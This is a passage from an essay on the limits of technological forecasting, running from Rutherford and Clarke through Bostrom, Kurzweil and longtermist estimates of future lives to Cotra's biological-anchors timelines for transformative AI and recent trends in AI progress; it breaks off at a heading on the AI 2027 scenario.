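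Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, later recalled that he read about the speech in the newspaper and was annoyed. He then thought of using neutrons, which have no charge. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard did not know which element would do this, and physicists did not learn about the fission of uranium until more than five years later. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. Rutherford had been right about protons, but he had wrongly concluded that no other method would work either.

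Clarke, whose own predictions Arb scored, analyzed such cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and distinguished two causes. A failure of nerve happens when a forecaster has all the facts needed but will not accept the conclusion they support. A failure of imagination happens when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow that it might exist.

One of Arthur C. Clarke's examples of failed nerve is a calculation that Professor A. W. Bickerton published in 1926 to show that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape from the Earth. A gram of nitroglycerine, a very powerful explosive, releases about 1,500, so it has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even with nothing to carry.

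Both figures are about right, but a rocket doesn't have to lift its fuel all the way. It burns most of the fuel early and leaves it behind. If the exhaust leaves the engine at 3 kilometers a second and the rocket has to reach 11.2, then its starting mass must be e^(11.2/3), or about 42 times the mass that escapes. (Gravity and air resistance make the real figure higher.) That takes a lot of fuel, but it is possible. The Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the formula in 1903, so Bickerton could have seen his mistake without any new discovery. A Soviet probe escaped from the Earth in January 1959.

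Clarke blamed Rutherford's mistake on a failure of imagination, and Comte's claim about the chemistry of the stars was the same kind of error. Clarke also proposed what is now called his first law: a distinguished elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says it is impossible is very probably wrong. His examples can't show how often such scientists are wrong, because he chose them from failed predictions. Scientists have also correctly said that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but correct claims of this kind get little attention.

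Clarke's examples are better evidence that showing something is impossible is logically harder than showing it is possible. An inventor needs only one method that works, while a skeptic has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose an expert knows of 20 ways to attempt something and is 95 percent sure that each will fail. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one works. Often the methods are not independent, since one obstacle may block several of them. But the calculation also leaves out methods the expert doesn't know about, and in 1933 the method that mattered was one of these.

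A limit forecast avoids this problem because a law of nature rules out every method at once. Bickerton thought he had made such a forecast, but he applied the conservation of energy to a projectile that carries all its fuel with it, and the law doesn't require people to use that kind of projectile.

Predicting that something won't happen by a certain date is much easier, because new methods take time to develop. Caplan won many of his bets this way. Rutherford would have been right if he had said only that nobody would get useful power from atoms in the 1930s, since a reactor first produced electricity in December 1951. Such predictions can still be wrong. One forecast that Kott and Perconti collected was that military networks in 2020 would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, but American soldiers were watching live video from drones by the mid-2000s.

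## Forecasts that assume a final stage of technology

Many of the forecasts in the last section named a year and got it wrong. Some philosophers and futurists avoid this problem by forecasting where technology will end up instead of when each invention will arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the distant future may even be easier to predict than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he gives the example of a traveler. People may not know where she will be after one hour, but they can be fairly sure that she will have reached her destination after five.

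The traveler has a destination, however, and it isn't clear that technology has one.

### Technological maturity and the completion conjecture

Bostrom's final stage is technological maturity, which he defined in 2013 as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level feasibly achievable.

He expects people to get there mainly because of the technological completion conjecture. This is the conjecture that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease," people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology." A technology is possible in this sense if the laws of physics and the available materials allow it.

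The conjecture gives no dates or methods, so neither Popper's proof nor MacIntyre's argument about the wheel rules it out. Bostrom argues that research priorities affect when people gain a capability more than whether they gain it. If governments neglect a capability, researchers may reach it by another route, or general progress may make it achievable with very little effort. People can still reach a goal that is a thousand feasible steps away, though it will probably take them a long time.

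Engineers can also show that some machines are possible long before anyone can build them, as Tsiolkovsky did for rockets. Bostrom calls this the best method available for judging the feasibility of future technology. But it shows only that a machine could be built, so the forecast that it will be built depends on the conjecture.

Bostrom accepts that people might never develop every possible capability. Some might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, for example because they need an enormously complex system that nobody can test in parts. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so.

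This could happen even if research goes on forever. If there is a 10 percent chance each century that somebody will build a certain machine, the chance that nobody has built it after 50 centuries is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. But suppose that discoveries keep getting more expensive, as Rescher thought, and the chance halves every century, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The chance that anybody will ever build the machine is then only about 19 percent. So the conjecture requires research both to continue and to stay productive enough.

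No observation could refute the conjecture, either. If a capability is still missing after 10,000 years, the conjecture's defenders can always say that people should keep trying.

### Simulated ancestors and the urn of inventions

Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) relies heavily on the concept of technological maturity. He argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilizations at our stage die out before reaching maturity, almost no mature civilization runs many detailed simulations of its ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

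Let f be the fraction of civilizations like ours that reach maturity, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each mature civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history, the share of all these people who live in simulations is:

f × N / (f × N + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand reaches maturity and each mature civilization runs a million simulations, f × N is 1,000 and the share is 99.9 percent.

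N is so large because of technological maturity. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating every human mind in history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. Such a computer could therefore run the simulation in about a millionth of a second.

But a civilization might survive for millions of years and never learn how to simulate a mind. If most civilizations were like that, all three of Bostrom's claims could be false. The completion conjecture rules this out, because it implies that a civilization that survives and keeps doing research will eventually learn how.

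In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (good) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, such as a way for anyone to make a nuclear explosion from household materials. If the urn contains a black ball, the completion conjecture implies that people who keep drawing will eventually draw it, but if the conjecture is false, they might draw forever without finding it.

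But Kauffman's work suggests that inventions make other inventions possible, so new balls keep appearing in the urn. A ball's color can also change, depending on what defenses people have. Smallpox would be a much worse weapon against a country with no vaccine than against one with plenty. Bostrom accepts that the order of inventions matters, and he recommends developing protective technologies first. But then claiming that the urn contains a black ball partly means predicting which defenses people will have when they draw it, and they may not have invented those defenses yet.

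### Kurzweil's cascade of curves

Bostrom gives no date for maturity, but Ray Kurzweil, whose shorter-range predictions Luu scored harshly, does. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. A single technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. By then another technology, with a steeper curve, has taken over. Technology as a whole can therefore grow exponentially even though no single technology does. Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He thinks intelligence will eventually spread from the Earth and rearrange the matter of the universe to compute as well as possible.

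This is more careful than extending a single curve, because Kurzweil expects every technology to reach its limits. But a successor has to be ready each time one does. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold over ten years and then stops. Performance improves 100,000-fold in 50 years if the next technology is always ready, but only 1,000-fold if each successor comes ten years late. The "law" is therefore a trend that depends on inventions nobody has made yet.

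Kurzweil traces the trend back through the first brains and the origin of life to the Big Bang. A chart of such milestones may show acceleration toward whatever year its author lives in, because people remember more of them from the recent past.

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a similar law in 1904. The world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years since 1840, and Adams came to believe that thought was accelerating in the same way. He predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. At his rate, coal output would have doubled twelve times between 1900 and 2020, but it doubled only about three and a half times. Other sources of energy took over from coal, as Kurzweil could point out. But even with oil, gas, nuclear power and everything else included, the world's energy use has doubled only about four times since 1900, so the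 new technologies didn't keep up with the trend.

Kurzweil's end point also conflicts with the exponential growth he predicts. Once people had used all the matter nearby, they would have to travel to get more, and the volume they could reach at a constant speed grows only with the cube of the time. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year of expansion, that volume would grow eightfold, while something that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. To keep growing exponentially, people would need a way around the speed-of-light limit. Kurzweil doesn't rule this out, but it would require new physics.

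### Everything possible, or nothing impossible

People who imagine a final stage of technology often claim both that everything possible will be built and that nothing will ever exceed certain physical limits. Unbounded growth of knowledge has very different implications for these two claims.

If there are infinitely many possible inventions, people will never have made them all. Each one might still be made eventually, just as someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will reach any given number without ever finishing. But this isn't guaranteed. Someone who counts 2, 4, 6 and so on will never reach 3, and research could likewise continue forever without producing some important capability.

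Bostrom's conjecture covers only "important basic" capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves those words out, so under its definition people eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow. If people can always find new uses for things, nobody could complete a list of all those capabilities. Bostrom's list might be short enough to complete, but somebody has to decide which capabilities are important before knowing what people will invent. In 1850, nobody would have listed the ability to split atomic nuclei, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei.

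Technological maturity may therefore come in some respects, such as the efficiency of motors, and not in others.

The claim about physical limits holds up much better. Nobody will get more than about 25 billion kilowatt-hours from a kilogram of matter, because that is all the energy it contains according to Einstein's E = mc². This forecast holds as long as the law does, but it gives only a maximum and doesn't show how close people will get to it.

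### How many people will ever live

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use physical limits to estimate the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, largely because so many people could live in it. These are two of their six scenarios:

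| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| People settle the Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |

Multiplying 10⁴ by 10¹⁰ gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion lives. These figures come from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021), which rounds less in its estimate for the Solar System. In that estimate, humanity lasts an average of 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries, with about 20 quintillion lives per century, for a total of 5 × 10²⁶ lives.

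The inputs for the Solar System rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of the Sun | 5 billion years | Physics |
| The Sun's output compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 billion times as much | Physics |
| Lives per century on Earth | 11 billion | A UN population projection for 2100, extended indefinitely |
| How long people survive | 2.5 billion years | Halfway between a million years and the life of the Sun |
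| People capture all of the Sun's light and live on it | Yes | Unknown technology |
| People want to have that many children | Yes | Unknown choices |

Newberry calls the Sun's power a very conservative figure for a "technologically mature civilisation," since less than 0.1 percent of a star's mass ever turns into starlight and people might find better sources. So 20 quintillion is a limit of relying on sunlight rather than a physical limit, much as people in 1900 were limited by relying on coal.

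Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of future lives in each scenario by the scenario's probability, without claiming that people will settle the Solar System. Settlement would allow 10²⁷ future lives, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would add 10¹⁸ to the expected number. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, their low estimate is 10¹⁸, and their "restricted" estimate, which leaves out space settlement, is 10¹⁴.

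Greaves and MacAskill's example of a search for dangerous asteroids shows how much this choice matters. Finding every remaining asteroid more than ten kilometers wide would cost at most $1.2 billion. The chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. On these figures, each $100 spent on the search reduces the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Spending $100 on bed nets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives.

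| Expected future lives | Lives gained per $100 of asteroid search |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 |

So the search is either about ten million times better than bed nets or nearly a thousand times worse, depending mostly on how likely people are to leave the Earth in large numbers. Greaves and MacAskill point out that there is no known scientific obstacle to settling space, and that it would be overconfident to be almost certain it won't happen. That is a good argument against a probability of zero, but it gives little help in deciding whether the probability is one in ten or one in a billion. They also estimate that work on AI safety is better than bed nets even on the restricted estimate, but they admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their figures for AI.

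### Masrani against Daniel

As Masrani argued in *A case against strong longtermism*, estimates like these give invented numbers the same standing as real data. The post led to a long exchange with Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

One of Masrani's objections was that the expected value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. Daniel answered that the same reasoning would prevent him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party, since a housemate might walk in and shout any of infinitely many numbers. He can ignore nearly everything about the future except the number of guests, and a longtermist can do the same with the number of people alive in a trillion years. Daniel is right about this, but he can estimate the number of guests because he knows whom he invited and how reliable his friends are, and he concedes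 that finding a sensible probability for the distant future may be prohibitively hard.

Masrani also relied on Popper's proof that no society can predict its own future knowledge. Daniel replied that longtermists can make conditional predictions, as Popper allowed, and that some long-range forecasts are clearly possible, including those of astronomers and climate scientists. Daniel's argument is again stronger, because Greaves and MacAskill don't describe any future discovery. Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. But the proof doesn't apply to a forecast of when a technology will arrive, and this one has come to look much less nonsensical since 2021.

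In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, Masrani uses his contrast between laws and trends to argue that climate forecasts differ in kind from forecasts of advanced AI. Daniel thinks they differ only in degree, since a forecaster can also make a conditional claim about AI, such as what a brain's worth of computing would cost if Moore's law continued. He is right, because climate forecasts also depend partly on trends, but the difference is very large. Climate scientists have a tested theory that connects carbon dioxide to warming, while nobody has a comparable theory that connects the price of computing to what a machine will be able to do.

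Masrani also accuses Greaves and MacAskill of "false linearity," the mistake of extending a trend forever, because they multiply centuries by lives per century. But that multiplication is valid, since the total always equals the number of centuries times the average per century, whether the population rises, falls or stays the same. The average deserves criticism instead, because it assumes technology that nobody has.

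Daniel also argues that people have to act on some view of the future, however uncertain. Few people think governments should ignore climate change just because they can't foresee the batteries of 2050. Daniel's point is true, but needing a numerical forecast doesn't make it any more informative. That need can also be a reason to look for actions that depend less on the forecast.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss the more troubling case of a medieval longtermist, who would have known nothing of the scientific revolution and might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity through violence. They reply that people can include a catch-all for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still act rationally on what they know. That may be right, but the medieval longtermist could have included a catch-all too, and it would hardly have stopped the violence. A catch-all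 allows for unknown discoveries without showing whether they will make today's plan look wise or terrible.

### A model in which influence fades

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) asks how quickly our influence on the future would have to fade for the near future to matter more.

In Tarsney's main example, a donor can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on preventing human extinction. The public health spending would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney counts as one unit of value. The spending on extinction would very slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that all the work people could do in that time, 10¹⁶ hours, would raise this chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

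If humanity survives and stays on Earth, Tarsney assumes it will produce 600,000 units of value a year. But the donor's contribution matters only until something cancels it. A later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to take its place. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Adding this up over all future years gives an average of 1/r years before the first one, so the donation is worth roughly:

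2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 / r = 0.000000012 / r

The donation beats public health only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one event every 80 million years. When r is very small, the formula overstates the donation's value, because the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable. In Tarsney's other model, people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The value at stake then grows with the cube of time, and the donation beats public health if such events happen less than once every 7,400 years.

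| Average time between canceling events | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if people settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows r. Tarsney thinks it is probably below one in a hundred per year, but can't rule out values so small that they would hardly matter over the whole life of the stars. This uncertainty strengthens the case for trying to improve the far future. Suppose the donor expects people to settle the stars, and is 99 percent sure that canceling events come every 1,000 years but allows a 1 percent chance that they come every million years. The average value of trying to prevent extinction is then about 0.01 × 47 million, or 470,000 units. So the donor should apparently choose it, despite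 being 99 percent sure that public health is about 3,000 times better.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may depend on a willingness to bet on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, which philosophers call fanaticism. His model improves on multiplying centuries by lives because it accounts explicitly for how benefits fade over time. But r, the rate of events that cancel a benefit, depends partly on future inventions, and Tarsney notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of today's worst dangers. The model also leaves out discoveries that would turn the benefit into a harm, as happened to some of the best-intentioned efforts of the Middle Ages.

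### Deciding without a reliable forecast

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, whom Bostrom quotes, argue that preparing for the future requires knowledge, close attention to the present, and institutions that can learn and adapt, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom answers that all three depend on some prediction, if only that the lessons of the past will still apply. Both sides have a point.

A coastal town doesn't know how far the sea will rise. It can build a low wall for $10 million or a high wall for $40 million. It can also build a low wall on stronger foundations for $15 million, then raise that wall later for another $30 million. If the sea rises a lot and the wall is still low, flooding will cause $90 million of damage.

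| Choice | Total cost if the sea rises a little | Total cost if the sea rises a lot | Most the town could regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $10 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| High wall | $40 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| Low wall that can be raised | $15 million | $45 million | $5 million |

The regret is the difference between what the town pays and what the best choice for that future would have cost. The wall that can be raised is never the cheapest choice, but its cost is close to the cheapest in both futures, and the town can see this without putting a probability on either. The town still has to predict that the sea will rise slowly enough to leave time for building, so Bostrom is right that some forecasting remains. But this is much easier than predicting the height of the sea in 2100.

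Similarly, Popper wanted governments to make small reforms, compare the results with what they had expected, and correct mistakes before they became too big. One participant in the discussion of Masrani's post, who broadly supports longtermism, said that people who work on problems within our "foresight horizon" find out whether they were right, which improves their judgment.

Taking small steps doesn't help when the first mistake could be the last, because nobody can learn from human extinction or uninvent a technology that causes catastrophe. Bostrom argues that people can avoid some traps only by seeing them in advance. Against such dangers, it makes sense to look for measures that are useful in many different futures. Stronger health systems, which Greaves and MacAskill discuss as a protection against extinction, would also save lives in an ordinary epidemic, so the money would be well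 spent even if nobody ever settled another planet. A plan that benefits only people around distant stars would achieve nothing if the forecast that people will settle there were wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill also suggest paying for research or saving money until people know more. Benjamin Franklin tried saving. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with part to be paid out after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Franklin had wanted the cities to lend the money to young craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships, but apprenticeship declined and borrowers became hard to find. Boston used part of its fund for a technical school, which opened in 1908 and taught students about electrical machinery.

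## Predicting the date of transformative AI from computing power

Kurzweil based his date for the merger of human and machine intelligence on a trend in technology as a whole. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked the narrower question of how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody would be able to afford that much.

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped run. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his Cold Takes summary of her report, Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" mainly to mean AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. AI systems now do much of that work but not all of it, so nobody can score Cotra's date yet. But people can already check the smaller forecasts about spending, prices and research that she based the date on.

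### From a brain to a date

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated computing as the main bottleneck, which let her replace a vague question with a measurable one. The unit of computing is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors:

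- A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 32. That makes 10²⁴ operations for growing up.
- All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history together performed something like 10⁴¹.
- An artificial neural network as powerful as a brain would need an amount in between. It depends on how long the network has to act before it finds out whether it did well, which could be seconds or years.
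- A network might also need only about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, since the genome is all that evolution passes on.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low.

Cotra then estimated how fast the supply of computing power would grow. Companies can spend more on each training run, chips can deliver more operations per dollar, and researchers can find algorithms that get the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying the three yearly growth factors gives the growth of "effective compute," and the forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the requirement. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

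This is an arrival forecast made out of rate forecasts, and one of the rates is the speed at which people have new ideas.

### Moving one growth rate

Suppose that a transformative system would need 10³⁵ operations with the algorithms of 2020. (This number is only for illustration, though it lies well within the range of the anchors.) Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of 10¹² from GPT-3's level. If it grows by a constant factor g every year:

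years needed = 12 / log₁₀ g

The next table uses two growth rates for computing and three for algorithms. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but later data suggest a factor of 3.

| Growth in computing per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Year the lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.3 | × 2.6 | 2049 |
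| × 2 | × 1.7 | × 3.4 | 2043 |
| × 2 | × 3 | × 6 | 2035 |
| × 3.6 | × 1.3 | × 4.7 | 2038 |
| × 3.6 | × 1.7 | × 6.1 | 2035 |
| × 3.6 | × 3 | × 10.8 | 2032 |

If computing doubles every year, changing the figure for algorithms alone moves the date by 14 years.

The date of 2038 is also less realistic than it looks. By then a training run would use about nine billion times as much computing as GPT-3, which cost roughly $5 million to train. Even if chips delivered 40 percent more computing per dollar every year, the run would cost about $110 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Companies would have to slow the growth of their training runs long before that, which would delay the date. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, the date moves up to 2032 and the run costs about $290 billion, a huge but not absurd sum. Faster algorithmic progress therefore brings the date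 forward and makes spending limits less likely to delay it.

Uncertainty about how much compute is required changes the predicted date less than one might expect, because exponential growth covers even an enormous difference fairly quickly. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If effective compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, they give dates of 2022 and 2063. If it grows by a factor of 10.8 a year, they give 2021 and 2037. World3 behaved in much the same way for the same reason.

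Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date even if it can't pick out a year. That seems a fair use, though neither limit is firm. Companies had already trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations by 2022 without transforming the world, so the lifetime anchor was too low on its own. The upper limit assumes that once enough computing is available, somebody will find a design that uses it, which isn't guaranteed.

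### Which input was wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2043 now seems late, and most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Astral Codex Ten traces the mistake using a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with data that the research group Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computing, so they had more or less foreseen the boom in giant data centers. They had not accounted for companies extending their training runs. Their main error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's figures show algorithmic efficiency growing by about 200 percent a year, or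 a factor of 3, while computing grew by a factor of 3.6.

Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of six image-recognition programs. The best program from 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by roughly 70 percent a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, and nobody could work directly on a transformative AI that didn't exist.

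Her reasoning was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy task for which most of the possible reductions in computing power had already been made.

Popper may deserve some credit here, since the input that was most wrong was the one that measures new knowledge. But it was also the input that had received the least work, and the failure of a hasty estimate from six programs doesn't show that nobody could have made a better one.

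Forecasting is difficult partly because the gains from better algorithms can depend on computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A researcher who tests it on small runs will hardly notice it, while one who tests it on large runs will credit the algorithm with a gain that also depended on bigger computers, and would be wrong to expect the same gain if computing stopped growing. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress often enough to keep this error small. In his illustration, a year's progress is a factor of about 3 measured at the new scale and 2.5 at the old one.

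Progress may also need less computing than the trend suggests. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest run in 2026 would use about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on figures from co-founder Jared Kaplan. The comparison is rough, since the trend follows the largest models and Anthropic also releases small ones.

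Cotra was largely right that more computing and better algorithms would drive AI forward, but her predicted date for transformative AI looks about twenty years too late. To predict when a cause will produce its effect, a forecaster also needs to know how fast the cause is growing, and a small error in the yearly growth rate compounds over decades.

### Twenty years away

AI researchers were predicting when human-level AI would arrive long before anyone estimated the computing power it would need. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and reported in 2012 that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also found that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts.

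Twenty years is a convenient distance for a forecast because it is close enough to matter but far enough away that nobody will soon ask the forecaster to explain a wrong prediction. Hawking twice predicted a complete theory of physics within twenty years.

Cotra's first median was more than 30 years ahead, outside the usual range, but her 2022 revision was 18 years ahead and Davidson's date was 20 years ahead at publication. They may have drifted toward the usual range, but this is weak evidence of that, because any forecaster whose date moves from 33 years ahead to 5 must pass through 20 on the way. Their method also has an advantage over Simon's hunch, because Crox could check its inputs one at a time and find the bad one.

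Some newer forecasts give dates well before the usual range. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a model in the *Notes* of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It has eight parameters and is related to, but simpler than, a model from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It predicts that 99 percent of AI research will be automated around 2032.

### The trend that broke in February

A rate that had barely changed for years began to change quickly in the month Kwa published his model. The evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026.

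A language model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the average loss over a text is called log-perplexity. OpenAI measures this on some of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token was 37 percent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 percent. OpenAI's model began to solve important open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76, or 47 percent.

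In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken OpenAI more than six years at the old rate, but takes 11 months at the new one.

Someone who extended the trend in January 2026 would therefore have expected 0.76 in the early 2030s. The random-walk formula for solar prices would not have given enough warning either, because it accounts for error in measuring the drift but not for changes in the drift.

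A forecaster had reason to expect a slowdown. Some of the code is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss can't fall to zero. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, but suppose it is 0.60 and each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining gap. Starting from 0.90, the loss would fall by 0.030 in the first year, 0.027 in the second, 0.024 in the third, and so on.

The sevenfold figure depends on few data points. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, only a handful from after the break, and admits that its test set is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi also mentions a worry that the scores may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, so uncorrected scores would understate some of the earlier progress and make the break look sharper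 than it was.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also suggests a more ordinary explanation of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research and unused computing all at once. OpenAI gives most of the credit to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The numbers fit gw's explanation fairly well. From GPT-4 in 2023 to the model that scored 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in a little over three years, or between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, which is only about twice the old rate. If gw is right, extrapolating from the new trend would be as big a mistake as extrapolating from the old one was.

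### Better models with the same loss

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on a general index of capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and from letting the model reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the other three but a lower capability score than o1.

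thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from these later stages. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures of capability sped up at around the time reasoning models arrived. So even Cotra's account of the cause needs a qualification. Computing did matter, but companies found a profitable way of using it that a forecast based on the cost of one big training run could easily miss.

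The feedback that Davidson added in 2023 may now matter too. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgment.

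Such a change would greatly affect the simplified forecast. In the fastest case, with effective compute growing by a factor of 10.8 a year, slightly less than half of the original gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, remains at the end of 2026. If progress on that scale then ran twice as fast, the lines would cross in about 2029 instead of 2032.

Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

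## The AI 2027 scenario and its Popperian critics

Pachocki did not say what he expects AI to do next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had tried to forecast its progress almost three years ahead, often month by month. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *AI 2027* calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go, but says a concrete forecast would at least let people check later who had been right.

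### A company that automates its own research

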